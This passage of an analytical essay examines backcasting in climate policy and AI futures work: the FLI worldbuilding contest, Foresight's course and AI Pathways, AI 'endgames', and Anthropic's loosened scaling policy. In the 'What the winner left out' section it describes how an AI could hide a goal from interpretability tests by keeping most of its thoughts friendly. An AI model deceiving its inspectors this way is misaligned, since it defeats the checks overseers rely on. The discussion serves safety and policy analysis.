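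| British carbon budgets | In law and in the plans the law requires | The minister | An independent committee every year, then campaigners, businesses and courts |
| Pathways to 1.5 and 2 °C | In published model assumptions and results | No one | Other researchers |

Carbon removal appears in two of these rows, so they can be compared slightly more closely. For the global pathways, academic critics pointed out that governments were neglecting the condition, and no government had to answer them. In October 2025 the British government published a plan that relied on removals, and by the following June an official body had reported to Parliament that the details were missing. The government has to respond to that report and explain itself again next year, though it may still fail to deliver the removals.

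Ownership also matters because people who can release themselves from a condition will often do so when it becomes burdensome, as some AI companies have done with their own safety commitments. A minister cannot cancel a carbon budget just because it has become inconvenient, since Parliament imposed the duty. The Dutch ministries had made no such commitment to anyone else.

These three cases cannot isolate the effect of backcasting. All three began with a goal, so there is no comparison with a similar programme that planned forward. They also differ in country, period, cost and the number of people who had to change their habits. Governments might legislate only for conditions they already intend to meet. If so, the British budgets have lasted partly because ministers were willing to keep them, and the same law would do less for a condition ministers disliked from the start.

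Britain's record gives some support to that suspicion. Almost half of the fall in its emissions since 2008 came from electricity supply, where it closed coal-fired power stations and built renewable ones without asking most households to do anything. The same Act, budgets and yearly reports cover heating, but replacing boilers means persuading millions of people to have work done in their homes, and Britain still has one of the lowest market shares for heat pumps in Europe.

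## How existential-hope exercises apply the method to AI

Workshop organizers cannot place a legal duty on a minister, as the British Parliament did, but they can get participants to write conditions that a government or company could later adopt. Each condition would need to state what must be true, by when, who must act and what would show that it had failed. Two American non-profits have run exercises in which people imagine good futures with AI. The Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from technology, held a contest in 2022. The Foresight Institute has held workshops and a hackathon under the name Existential Hope, and it released an online course in 2025.

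### The 2022 contest

Entrants to the contest described a world in 2045 that had to be both plausible and attractive. It did not have to be likely, since the organisers were not asking for predictions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition*, a summary page, 144 teams entered, with 352 members from 44 countries, and 20 became finalists. The ground rules come from the Future of Life Institute's *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*:

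- The year is 2045, and AGI has existed for at least five years.
- Technology is advancing rapidly, and AI is transforming one sector after another.
- The United States, the EU and China maintain an uneasy balance of power, while India, Africa and South America are rising.
- The world has avoided major wars and other catastrophes on a global scale.
- Life is far from dystopian, and people have good reason to be hopeful.

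Each entry needed a timeline from 2022 to 2045, with at least two events (such as an invention) and one figure (such as a rise in GDP) for every year. Entrants also wrote two short stories about a day in 2045, made a picture, video or piece of music, and answered a list of questions. The first question was how the entrant's world had kept AGI safe and controlled, given that AGI had existed for years and people were still alive. The answer had to be under 250 words. Other questions covered how the world had avoided an AI arms race and whether countries had changed how they governed new technology.

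The rules stipulate that AGI arrives without a catastrophe, which many people doubt, but entrants had to explain how that happened. In the energy example, this would be like writing "storage is cheap" into the end state and then requiring the planners to describe how it became cheap. The organisers added a note in January 2022 saying they had fixed the outcome deliberately, so that entrants would concentrate on how people might avoid wars, upsets of power and catastrophes as AGI arrives.

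The design had weaknesses as a backcast. Entrants didn't have to start from 2045 and could fill in the timeline from 2022 onward. Nor did they have to say who was responsible for keeping AGI safe or what would have shown that the safeguards were failing. They had little room to do so. The launch announcement allowed about 5,750 words for the stories and the answers to its fourteen questions, excluding the timeline, and the safety answer could take up only about 4% of that.

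### Playing on easy mode

Some online commenters on the announcement thought entrants would make the problem too easy. One compared the contest to asking people in January 2020 for optimistic stories about COVID. The writers would make the virus less infectious, the masks more effective and the public more willing to obey lockdowns. A government that relied on these stories would prepare for a milder disease than the real one, and might impose lockdowns strict enough to harm the economy but too lax to control the virus.

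Writers of stories about AI can likewise make favourable assumptions about how hard alignment is, how fast AI improves, and how likely smaller accidents are to give people warning. The critic objected to favourable assumptions about things nobody can choose, but not to stories that required people to do something very difficult, since people can aim at that. Unlike the Georgia Basin workshops, the contest did not separate what entrants thought likely from what they preferred, so a reader often can't tell whether an entrant believed alignment would be easy or only needed it to be for the story.

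Others doubted that all the ground rules could hold at once. Someone who expects AI to become far more capable than people within a couple of years of AGI will find it hard to imagine the same great powers in the same uneasy balance five years later. One of the organisers replied that they had deliberately kept much of the world familiar in order to vary one thing at a time. The organiser also cited the forecasting site Metaculus, which then put the chance that the move from AGI to far more capable AI would take more than 60 months at about 20%. That estimate is enough to show that the rules were possible, but it also means that entrants were describing a scenario with roughly a one-in-five chance, before considering how likely peace was.

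Another participant in the discussion suggested a way around the difficulty. Since "AGI" is ambiguous, an entrant could use the term for a system that appears seven years before any drastic change, and set the story two years before the change. The story would follow the rules, but the entrant would have explained only how people controlled the weaker system.

### How the entrants kept AGI safe

The *FLI June 2022 Newsletter* announced the results on 1 July (Jones, 2022). First prize went to "To Light", by Mako Yass, who has a background in programming and philosophy. Yass explained the world on the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Imagine*. He expects that as developers train more powerful systems, one will quite suddenly begin to make its own plans, and people may then be unable to turn it off. Developers in "To Light" therefore test a system before they release it, to find out what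 it intends and what future it expects. A research team might report, for example, that a new system expects humanity to go extinct within fifty years of its release. Yass hopes the shock would lead to a global alliance that would build a safe AGI.

A team of seven from two research centres at Cambridge won a second prize with "Core Central", a world run largely by a supercomputer under Antarctica. *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), a summary from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, describes two safeguards in this world. One is a new United Nations agency that employs people and AI avatars to make sure the central system considers values from many cultures. The other, which the team considers more important, is an enormous increase in funding for alignment research from the late 2020s that allows people to take the first steps toward AGI safely.

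The summary gives an approximate date for the funding but not its source or amount, and more money would not guarantee that the research succeeded. An AI system created the agency only after the central system and its regional counterparts had started to operate. If that AI had been misaligned, it could have designed an agency that would not detect the misalignment.

Jackson Wagner's entry, World-88, also won a prize and has a much longer chain of causes. In 2024 China encourages its local governments to automate their paperwork with AI. The experiments go so well that other countries start competing to govern best. They use AI to analyse policies and compare them using prediction markets, in which people bet on results. In 2038 military AI systems on either side of the South China Sea misread each other's manoeuvres, and for about a day China and the United States each believe the other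 is invading. The scare makes AI safety the most urgent issue in the world. In 2040 the superpowers agree to merge the leading AI projects into one international effort to solve alignment, and to suppress advanced research outside it.

This comes much closer to a derived condition, since each step helps explain the next and the actors have reasons for their actions. The dates leave no margin, though, because the ground rules require AGI to exist by 2040, the year the agreement is adopted. The improvement in government also begins by accident, so nobody could take responsibility for bringing it about. Wagner has written that the story depends on luck he does not expect in the real world, and that nobody should treat it as a sign that alignment will work itself out. When he returned to the online discussion as a finalist, he accepted that in some respects he was "playing on easy mode".

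Entrants could also answer the safety question without describing much of a mechanism. The Harmonic AGI Team, not among the winners discussed here, imagined an algorithm called Unity Logic that turned AI developers away from speed and profit and toward "harmonization". AGI emerged from it in 2039, after almost fifteen years of scrutiny by councils and committees. That is a long time, and the scrutiny rightly came before AGI. But in the team's account, people were still debating whether the AGI would have appropriate goals, and the team doesn't explain what settled the question. *Timeline to 2045* (dw2, 2022), a post by another entrant, credits a global safety project built around a set of "Singularity Principles". A list of principles can be a good start, but someone still has to find out whether a system follows them.

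### What the winner left out

Of these worlds, "To Light" has the condition that is easiest to check. Developers must carry out the test before they release a system, and there is a result that would show danger. Because Yass had specified the test in such detail, he could also work out how it might go wrong. He did so in an appendix that he published separately. He mentioned it in a comment on a list of recommended entries by Wagner, in *Here are the finalists from FLI’s $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, where he suggested that some readers might prefer to see his proposals in a "brighter and harsher light". (Wagner's list calls the entry World-281. It is the same world as "To Light", since both feature Brightmoss, a living medicine that cures most diseases.)

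In the appendix, Yass explains how the test would work. Researchers look inside the AI for the patterns that represent well-known facts, and use those to decode how it represents everything else it knows. They then find the process the AI uses to answer its own questions, and insert questions of their own. For instance, they might ask whether things like humans would still be walking around somewhere like Earth a century after the AI gained free access to the internet. If the answer is no, they take the result to world leaders.

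However, an AI could prepare for the inspection. It might make most of its thoughts sincerely friendly to people while a small hidden part kept its original goal and waited. Researchers who sampled its thoughts would almost always find friendly ones. Yass had considered this problem before the deadline but set it aside to submit his entry, and he admits in the appendix that he does not know how to prevent it. An early version of the entry also implied that the test could show that a system was aligned, which he later corrected.

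Passing the test is therefore weak evidence of safety, and failing it is not conclusive evidence of danger. An AI might predict that the number of human bodies will fall sharply because people have chosen to live in some other form. Yass still thinks the test is worth having, because it only needs to produce alarming answers some of the time to persuade governments to cooperate. On this view, the test gives people a reason to slow down and do the work that might make AGI safe, so the world of "To Light" also requires governments to respond to the warning and researchers to succeed in that work.

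Another reason Yass gives for the appendix is that he had noticed some of the worst risks while writing the entry but thought it would be irresponsible to discuss them in something meant for the general public. That choice is understandable, but it means readers of an attractive future may not learn about the conditions that worry its author most, even when the author has thought about them carefully.

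### How much survives in a summary

Far more people will read a summary of one of these worlds than its timeline and all the answers. The table compares a longer account by each world's creators with a shorter description written to interest readers or listeners. The short description of "Core Central" comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World* (2023), which introduces another episode of the podcast. The other two short descriptions come from Wagner's list.

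| World | Safety conditions in the longer account | What the short description covers | Conditions that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| To Light | Tests before release, an alarmed public, a global alliance | A fungus that improves health, and vast structures around the sun | None |
| Core Central | Much more funding for alignment, and a UN agency | One central AGI that governs a world beyond nation states | None |
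| World-88 | Better government, a near-war, a treaty in 2040, one shared project, control of rival research | Governments improve, recognise the danger of misaligned AI and agree on a plan | Better government and an international agreement, without dates |

A summary of World-88 keeps the story's conditions because the story is about how governments become wiser and can therefore deal with AI. A summary that left out the alignment problem wouldn't explain what the reforms were for. In "Core Central", by contrast, the extra funding comes well before the part of the story that people find interesting, so someone can describe the supercomputer and its avatars without mentioning it. Like the sentence "storage is cheap", the funding is easy to leave out, even though "Core Central" presents it as the most important safeguard.

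The type of summary also affects which details it includes. The podcast's description of "To Light" includes the test and the requirement that it happen before release, but omits the possibility that an AI could deceive the researchers. Wagner was recommending the same world to people who like wild science fiction, so he chose to mention the fungus.

The summary of World-429, another finalist on his list, begins, "AGI is kept at a distance from practically impacting the world", while narrower AI changes everything. The narrow-tools pathway in the medical example partly depended on this restraint. The summary includes this condition but leaves out who keeps AGI at a distance and what happens if one company stops doing so.

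These comparisons are only illustrative, because they cover just a few worlds and the summaries differ in length and purpose. Wagner was also summarising his own entry, and presumably knew which parts he cared about. A fair test would have independent writers shorten all twenty finalist entries to the same length. Researchers could then check whether conditions that other parts of the story depend on survive more often than those that stand alone.

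### Existential Hope Day and the hackathon

The Foresight Institute asked less of participants at its workshop in San Francisco on 27 February 2023, described in *Existential Hope Day 2023* (Duettmann and Erkers, 2023). The workshop mainly aimed to clarify what positive futures might look like. Toby Ord, who had helped introduce the phrase "existential hope", spoke there, and another session covered forecasting and AI alignment. Participants produced six scenarios, each presented in a few paragraphs in the report.

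In the scenario "Good Singularity", technology advances at the best possible rate and "is aligned with human values". Alignment here is purely a stipulated condition, listed among the world's attributes along with a universal basic income and protection for wildlife. The scenario gives some dated signs of progress. After ten years, there are fewer wars, Congress has higher approval ratings, and there are "windfall trusts", presumably funds for sharing large profits from AI. After fifty years, the good world has fully arrived. Someone could check the approval ratings, but they could rise without any progress on alignment.

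Participants treated AI in several other ways. "AI-enabled Personal Flourishing" describes apps that help people sleep, save money and make decisions that fit their values. It at least states a requirement, that society must ensure AI aligns with society's values, but "society" is too broad to hold responsible. In "Human-AI Partnership/Paretotopia", AGI provides abundance and settles differences between communities, and nobody asks why people can trust it to do so. "Multigenerational Habitat in Space" has fish ponds on spaceships and sports in zero gravity, and the published description does not mention AI.

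Two of the groups named obstacles. "Epistemic Revolution" describes a world in which AI helps people learn much faster. It lists the difficulty of protecting privacy while using AI, and also calls for sharing AI's benefits equally and preventing a few people from controlling it. "Flying Cows", in which people ride flying electric bicycles over the countryside, lists climate change and the concentration of AI in the hands of corporations as obstacles to overcome first.

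Naming an obstacle improves on describing only the pleasant parts of a future, which research on positive fantasies gives some reason to distrust. But in both scenarios the obstacle appears in the last paragraph, after the description of the good world, with no explanation of how anyone overcame it. The scenario with flying bicycles would still make sense without its final paragraph, and the bicycles would be the same whether governments had broken up the large AI companies, taxed them or done nothing.

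One day of talks and group work leaves little time for more, and Duettmann and Erkers do not present the scenarios as plans. Still, the contest shows that a short exercise can include a compulsory question. If each group had needed to write even a hundred words on how people kept AI under control, "Good Singularity" could not have treated alignment as an attribute without explaining how it was achieved.

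In 2024 Foresight held a hackathon on designing institutions. Institutional design is a promising subject for a backcast because it starts with who should act, a question planners usually reach last. But an institution that has only been designed cannot yet meet any of the conditions the desired future requires. Anyone who relies on one also has to explain who will found it, who will pay for it and why powerful companies would obey it.

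### The worksheet of the 2025 course

The course makes the backward step explicit. People watch short lectures on Udemy, an online course site, and build a world for 2035 by filling in Existential Hope's *Worldbuilding Course Worksheet*. The fourth of the worksheet's five modules is called "Backcasting from Your 2035 Vision". People can then submit their world to an online gallery.

All participants begin from the same scenario, set in 2035. AI is powerful but still a tool under human direction, and it speeds up progress in medicine, energy, materials and space. But automation has disrupted office work, regulation has not kept up, and many people are missing out on the benefits. Participants may change the scenario, but the worksheet encourages them to stay within it.

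The premise is that people can control AI, and participants work out how to distribute its benefits. They might think hard about taxes, retraining and a basic income without asking why the AI in 2035 does what people tell it. Events since then suggest that the assumption of control was the more doubtful part. In August 2026, for example, the Future of Life Institute's newsletter reported a loss-of-control incident at OpenAI. The entrants of 2022 had to imagine a more capable kind of AI and explain how it stayed safe, whereas people who take the course can assume that it does. They choose between "Tool AI" and "Replacement AI" in the second module, and they state who drives the development of their chosen technology, but they don't have to explain what keeps it under human direction.

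In the backcasting module, participants first summarise their vision for 2035. They then answer these questions:

1. What happened in 2030 to move toward the vision?
2. What happened in 2033?
3. What marked success in 2035?
4. What is one potential obstacle or ethical tension?
5. What other paths could the world have taken?
6. What is one action that someone could take today?
7. Which part of the plan might be too idealistic, and how could it become more realistic?

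Participants start with the end state, as backcasters should, but the dates then run forward, from 2030 to 2033 to 2035. This order might not matter much by itself, since the effects of planning direction in the experiments were mostly modest. The focus on events in the first three questions matters more, because an event can move the world toward a vision without being required for it. Participants can therefore list pleasant developments until they reach the end state, without identifying what it requires.

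Suppose, as an invented example, that someone imagines a world in which every rural clinic uses AI to find cancer early. She might write that a national trial began in 2030, the health ministry bought the system in 2033, and late diagnoses had halved by 2035. She would discover that the trial starts a year too late only by working backward and asking what each step requires. For clinics to rely on the system in 2035, regulators would have to approve it by 2034. If they first wanted five years of observation to see whether patients diagnosed by AI lived longer, the trial would have to begin by 2029.

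The later questions are better. Participants name an obstacle and criticise their own plans, which is something like the mental contrasting that psychologists recommend. They also consider other paths, and may notice that some of their conditions are unnecessary. Asking for an immediate action is useful too, although participants don't have to say who would take it. But the exercise asks for only one obstacle, which is very few for a transformed world, and a participant who names unequal access to health care can answer without considering alignment or control.

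In the fifth module, participants summarize their worlds. They give a name, a vision, two technologies, the kind of AI that exists, a new or reformed institution, a changed sector, a crisis people overcame, reasons the future is desirable, and another self-critique. No heading covers what happened in 2030 and 2033, the other paths, or the immediate action. Participants could mention these under another heading, but most of the backcast will probably stay in the worksheet, which visitors to the gallery will not see.

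The summary preserves some of the doubts. Participants must say which part of their imagined world might have come about too easily, what barrier could block it, and how people solved the crisis. Most summaries of the contest entries include less than this. But a reader who learns that a plan may be too idealistic still doesn't know what has to happen, or by when.

A few changes would bring the worksheet much closer to the method in its title. After describing 2035, participants could ask what had to be true in 2034 for that world to work, who made it true, and how people would have noticed if it were false. They could then ask the same questions about 2031 and 2028. At least one condition would have to explain why AI remained under human direction, and the final summary would include a space for that condition.

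### What the organisers wanted

The organisers can reply that their aim was to get more people to think about good futures and say what they would like, rather than to produce plans. *FLI podcast series, Imagine A World*, a post by one of the contest's entrants, reports that the Future of Life Institute does not endorse any one idea from the contest and hopes to widen the conversation. The institute also wanted to meet people outside its usual circles, particularly artists and writers. The finalists on Wagner's list include a Kenyan team that imagined "digital nations" and a team that drew a four-page comic about a society that chooses its rulers by lot. A form with strict requirements for dates and tests might well have put such people off.

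This is a good defence of the workshops and the course, but only a partial defence of the contest. The strict rules did not put off everyone, since Yass told the podcast that he entered mainly because others had called the task impossible. The institute also wanted more than conversation. It described the entries as roadmaps, and hoped that the answers about safety and arms races would suggest policies it could investigate and then advocate. It had reason to think this might work, because several of its policy projects had begun at a similar event in 2019. For developing policy, it matters a great deal whether an answer names someone who could carry it out.

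The institute also hoped that the winning worlds would help it explain to the public what good the technology could do. It argued that people who hear about a risk are not satisfied by learning how much they can reduce it, because this gives them no reason to accept any risk at all. But if the benefits are the reason for accepting a risk, people also need to hear what the benefits depend on. Otherwise they may accept the risk of AGI for the sake of a cure without realising that the cure will arrive only if someone solves alignment, which nobody has promised to do.

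Little evidence exists on how the exercises affected participants. Yass said that worldbuilding had been really useful because vivid descriptions let people believe they can build something big and new, but he had won first prize and may not be typical. The institute continued the work by making podcast episodes about eight of the worlds, and in 2022 it helped launch a contest for television scripts set in a future that people could reach from the present. It later offered five prizes of $10,000 for educational material about superintelligence and its risks. None of this shows whether the 352 entrants came to understand the conditions for a good future better. The institute could still learn something about this by asking some of them to describe their worlds again from memory and checking whether they mention how AGI stayed safe.

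## AI strategies that start from a safe outcome

The contest and the course both asked participants to describe a good life with AI, but they differed in how much participants had to say about keeping AI safe. People who write AI strategy more often make safety part of the end state. They describe a world in which AI is unlikely ever to cause a catastrophe, then ask what that world requires. One project from the Existential Hope programme falls between the two approaches.

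### Two pathways to 2035

In August 2025 the Foresight Institute launched AI Pathways, two long scenarios by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers, who interviewed specialists and revised the reports after several rounds of feedback. The 26 contributors included Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had helped introduce the phrase "existential hope" ten years earlier. Both scenarios end in 2035. Foresight presents them as plausible under specific conditions and does not recommend either, but they are not neutral, because they are meant as alternatives to the race toward AGI.

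In the first scenario, Tool AI, people build very capable systems but limit their agency, or capacity to pursue goals without someone directing each step. The idea is that such tools could deliver many of the benefits people expect from AGI. For example, a tool might propose a thousand candidate drugs and leave a chemist to decide which to make.

The second scenario, d/acc, stands for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration. Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, coined the term and contributed to the scenario. In it, society develops technology quickly but favours inventions that protect people over those that help attackers. For instance, better air filters and faster vaccines would make an engineered virus less dangerous without anyone needing to control who had access to AI.

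The table lists conditions from the overview on Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* page and from descriptions of two interviews, The Existential Hope Podcast's *Tools or Agents?* (2025) and the Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025). The last row lists questions a planner would still have to answer.

| | Tool AI | d/acc |
|---|---|---|
| What must hold | AI remains controllable and has limited agency | Defensive technology develops early, and power stays dispersed |
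| Means | Incentives, legal liability, design choices, human oversight, democratic control | Coordination from the bottom up, infrastructure that protects privacy, systems built for resilience |
| Still to answer | Who stops a company that builds autonomous agents anyway? | Who pays for defences that earn no profit? |

Liability is one of these conditions. If a law made companies pay for any harm their autonomous agents did, insurers would charge more to cover an agent than to cover a tool that left decisions to a doctor. Hospitals would then have a financial reason to choose the tool. Anthony Aguirre, who contributed to the Tool AI scenario and heads the Future of Life Institute, has made a similar case in his own essays. He also wants limits on access, external guardrails and international cooperation, according to the institute's *Why we should build AI tools, not AI replacements (with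 Anthony Aguirre)*. International cooperation matters because a liability law in one country would do little about agents built and used in another.

Each scenario's name includes its main condition, so a summary is unlikely to omit it. The Future of Life Institute's list of projects, *Envisioning positive futures with technology*, gives each scenario only one sentence but still mentions that the systems are controllable and the development defensive. However, it leaves out most of the means of achieving the scenarios, as did the summary of World-429 in the contest.

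The launch post includes a backcasting question, what it would take to reach each future, but doesn't use the word "backcasting". The list of projects uses the word for Foresight's course.

### Milestones as forecasting questions

Foresight also worked with Metaculus, the forecasting site, to turn important milestones from both scenarios into questions. A forecasting question needs a deadline and a rule for deciding whether the event has happened, so a vague milestone such as "Countries hold AI companies responsible" would have to become something like "Will the United States or the EU pass a law by the end of 2028 that makes developers liable for harm done by autonomous agents?" Forecasters then estimate the probability and can revise it as news arrives.

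The exercise supplies two parts of a full condition, a date and a sign of failure. If the estimate for the liability law fell from 60% to 15% during 2027, supporters of Tool AI would learn a year before the deadline that the pathway was in trouble. But the question doesn't make anyone responsible for passing the law, and a low estimate might discourage people from trying, as the energy forecasts discouraged investment in renewables.

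How much a milestone reveals depends on how often it would happen anyway. Suppose someone gives the Tool AI pathway a 20% chance. She thinks the liability law has a 90% chance of passing if the world is on that pathway and a 30% chance if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the law's passage should raise her estimate for the pathway to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.43

If the law fails, her estimate should fall to

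(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 0.03

With these invented numbers, missing the milestone nearly rules out the pathway, and even reaching it leaves the pathway less than 50% likely. Good milestones for this purpose are events that are nearly necessary for the pathway.

Foresight offered $5,000 in prizes for the eight people who wrote the best comments on the questions. Rewarding comments instead of accurate predictions suits Foresight's aim of getting people to discuss the scenarios. The competition ended in November 2025, but the questions remain open for forecasts until 2030. Their answers can therefore show whether the world has taken the early steps of either pathway, but not whether it reaches the end state in 2035.

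### Theories of victory

Writers on AI governance have borrowed the term "theory of victory" from military strategy. A theory of victory consists of a lastingly safe outcome, called the endgame, and a strategy for reaching it. The endgame corresponds to the end state in backcasting, and the reasoning also starts there, although the two terms have separate histories.

An endgame has to keep the yearly risk of existential catastrophe very low, because even a small risk adds up. If the risk is r each year, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe for n years is (1 − r)ⁿ. At 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for a century is 37%. At 0.1% a year, it is 90% over a century but 37% over a thousand years. The endgame must also leave people free to decide later what kind of future they want, so a dictatorship that reliably prevented AI catastrophes would not qualify.

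The strategy must be plausible, which rules out asking every AI company to stop voluntarily tomorrow. It must also tell someone what to do, so hoping that AI will run into an unexpected technical barrier doesn't count, even if the barrier turns out to exist. Because nobody knows how fast AI will develop or how hard alignment is, the strategy should specify what to do in each case.

Nuclear weapons offer a precedent. After 1945, Albert Einstein argued for a world government. Bertrand Russell considered having the United States use its brief monopoly on the bomb to force other countries to disarm. The world instead came to rely on deterrence, in which each side refrains from attacking because the other would retaliate. No nuclear war has occurred under deterrence so far, but it depends on leaders continuing to act rationally, so it doesn't qualify as an endgame.

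Three endgames for AI recur in this literature. The signs of failure in the table are illustrations.

| Endgame | What must hold | Who must act | A sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | Nobody develops AI beyond an agreed threshold | Every state able to host such work, and international inspectors | A system can be trained on hardware that inspectors don't monitor |
| AI leviathan | One AI system, or an agency that uses it, prevents everyone else from building dangerous AI | The first developer of such a system, or a coalition of states | Its controllers can no longer correct it or switch it off |
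| Defensive acceleration | Defences stay ahead of attacks | Governments that fund defences, and the companies that build them | New attacks spread faster than defenders can respond |

A moratorium requires control over computing power, since developers need large numbers of specialised chips to train the most capable systems. That control becomes harder to maintain if researchers keep finding more efficient methods. If a dangerous system needs 10,000 chips today and the number halves every year, it would need about ten after ten years. Inspectors who began by watching a few hundred data centres would then have to watch offices and perhaps homes. A temporary moratorium that gives researchers time to work on alignment would avoid much of this difficulty, but it would only be a step toward an endgame.

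An AI leviathan would make enforcement easier, but someone must solve alignment before giving it power. It is therefore a poor choice for anyone who doubts that alignment will be solved in time. If a moratorium without a leviathan has a 30% chance of success, building the leviathan improves the odds of safety only if its developers have more than a 30% chance of controlling it. Even then, they might make a permanent mistake about whose interests it serves.

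Defensive acceleration would require less central control. But people can't always tell whether a technology will mainly help defenders. For example, a program that finds flaws in software can help a bank repair them or a thief exploit them. Companies also have little reason to pay for defences that mostly benefit others, so governments would probably have to fund them. If governments also had to slow down offensive technology, they would face many of the same problems in reaching international agreement as they would with a moratorium.

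The d/acc scenario describes a world in 2035, while the endgame of the same name has to remain secure for centuries. The endgame also includes little detail about what people would do with their safety. With no benefits such as cured diseases to report, a journalist summarising it can hardly leave safety out. This helps anyone worried that summaries will omit the conditions a good future requires, but it also gives journalists less reason to write about the endgame.

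### Starting from the outcomes to avoid

Planners can also begin with a catastrophe, as Robinson suggested in 1990. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute do this in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). They consider four dangers: people losing control of AI, malicious people misusing it, great powers going to war, and an authoritarian regime becoming permanent. They then examine four ways countries might respond to advanced AI.

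In Barnett and Scher's preferred scenario, countries first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to restrict dangerous AI work everywhere. They can later use it for an internationally agreed halt. In a second scenario, the United States races ahead in a national project and tries to control AI development worldwide. In a third, governments regulate lightly, much as they do now. In a fourth, countries hold one another back by threatening sabotage. Barnett and Scher consider the risk unacceptable in the last three scenarios.

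Planners who start from several dangers can more easily notice when a plan avoids one by making another worse. For example, a national project might keep advanced AI away from terrorists but give a rival state a reason to attack before the project is finished. A planner who considered only misuse could miss this. However, a list of dangers doesn't describe the world people want once they have avoided them, and it leaves out any danger its authors didn't imagine.

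The distinction between an off switch and a halt is useful to planners because building the switch, by registering chips and training inspectors, costs money but doesn't stop anyone's research. Countries that disagree about whether they will ever need a halt could still agree to make one possible. For each part of the off switch, a planner can ask who would build it and how long it would take. Much of the paper consists of such research questions, so it is more a plan for finding the conditions than a finished list of them.

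### A safety plan checked after two years

People rarely return to an AI strategy to see which of its conditions held. *Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of three posts on the forum LessWrong, does this for a plan that many AI safety researchers were following in 2024. It had three steps:

1. Buy time, mainly by persuading AI companies to adopt policies that would make them pause if their systems became too dangerous.
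2. Build AI that is capable enough to help with research, perhaps doubling or tripling researchers' productivity, and find ways to keep it aligned or under control.
3. Use that AI to work out how to make far more capable systems safe, and what policies they need.

The plan also assumed that governments would not halt AI development in the near future, but that companies might accept conditional limits. It assumed that people didn't have time to solve alignment without AI's help, that techniques that worked only on fairly weak systems would be good enough to get useful research out of those systems, and that researchers could describe the remaining problems precisely enough for AI to work on them.

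In *Have we already lost?*, the second post compares the plan with events up to early 2026.

| What the plan relied on | What happened by early 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies keep voluntary commitments to pause | Many adopted weaker policies than Anthropic's, some without any mention of ending a deployment, and Anthropic then loosened its own |
| Enough time | Progress was fast enough that nearly full automation of coding by 2028 could not be excluded |
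| Ambitious research pays off | None of the major programmes, including those to understand AI systems' inner workings, had succeeded in a big way |
| Government support | The US administration opposed "AI safety" and reversed some earlier steps |
| Anthropic as one base among several for safety research | Anthropic employed most of the field's talent, by the post's estimate |

The third post, *Have we already lost?*, still answers no. Simple techniques for aligning current systems had worked better than expected. Anthropic seemed more likely to gain and keep a lead, and governments outside the United States seemed more likely to have some influence. The American public also distrusted AI companies.

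The review has weaknesses as a test. The writer reconstructed the plan from memory in 2026, when some of the failures were already known, so hindsight may have affected which assumptions seemed important. The writer also wrote the posts very quickly and had helped write the original proposal for the company policies. One reader objected that the plan belonged to a particular group of researchers rather than the whole field. Others thought the post exaggerated Anthropic's dominance.

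Even so, working backward might have changed the plan. Its supporters put the least effort into the third and last step, the one closest to a safe outcome, and many hoped to improvise when they got there. A backcaster would start with that step and ask which problems AI had to solve, what form the answers would take, and who would check them, before deciding how much extra time to seek. This is a single case, and starting with the last step wouldn't have made the answers easier to find, but it would have made the gap in the plan harder to ignore in 2024.

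### Anthropic withdraws a pledge

The plan depended most on one condition, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the policy's if-then commitment, if a model reached a specified level of dangerous capability, Anthropic would not continue until it had adequate safeguards. Such a commitment starts from a capability that developers might reach and doesn't describe the desired future, so it isn't a backcast. But it states what must hold, before which event, and who must act, so it has most of the parts of a full condition.

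Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The company dropped its pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that a pause by one careful developer could leave the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would continue and set the pace of development. The new policy relies on published plans for improving safety, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and on regular Risk Reports.

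Anthropic's argument is a serious one, and it resembles the problem of restraint in the medical example. But the argument was just as strong when Anthropic made the pledge as when it withdrew it. The pledge mattered most in a close race, because that is when a company is most tempted to continue, and the new policy exempts that situation.

That month, Semafor reported that Anthropic had eased its restrictions to avoid slowing development, and the newsletter Transformer described "the end of voluntary pauses". Journalists could identify the change because the old policy was public and specific enough to compare with the new one. If Anthropic had only promised to be careful, it could have relaxed its practices without revising the policy.

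Anthropic could withdraw the pledge without outside approval, unlike a British government that wants to abandon its carbon budgets, and the only consequence was some bad press. The episode shows that a company can withdraw a written condition but can hardly do so unnoticed. It doesn't show whether public attention makes a company more reluctant to withdraw one, since nobody knows how much sooner Anthropic might have dropped a vaguer promise.

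### The problem of time

Sustainability planners usually look 25 to 50 years ahead, whereas AI planners don't agree on whether they have two years or twenty-five.

In June 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, where about 1,700 people had made forecasts on the question, was that the first "weakly general" AI would be announced on 23 June 2028, with a range from November 2026 to March 2032. "Weakly general" means roughly that a single system can pass a set of tests, including a conversation test, a mathematics exam and an old video game. A month later, the site's median forecast for the first general AI system, a much more demanding question, was October 2032.

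AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* assumes even faster progress at the upper end, with superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arriving in 2030 unless governments act decisively to prevent it.

Others expect much slower progress. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reported a median date for AGI of 2050 among its experts and 2047 among its superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. Those dates apply only if AGI arrives this century, which the panel gave a median probability of 80%. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since the institute asked about AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, a much higher standard than passing a few tests.

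The lead-time rule shows how much the disagreement matters. Suppose countries want an agreement to restrict dangerous AI, with inspectors to verify compliance. Negotiation takes three years, ratification takes one, and registering chips and training inspectors then takes two. Engineers also need four years to develop ways of checking what the chips are doing, but they can do this during negotiation and ratification, so the whole process takes six years. That may be optimistic, since governments spent more than a decade negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997.

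| Event the scheme must precede | Forecast date | Latest start |
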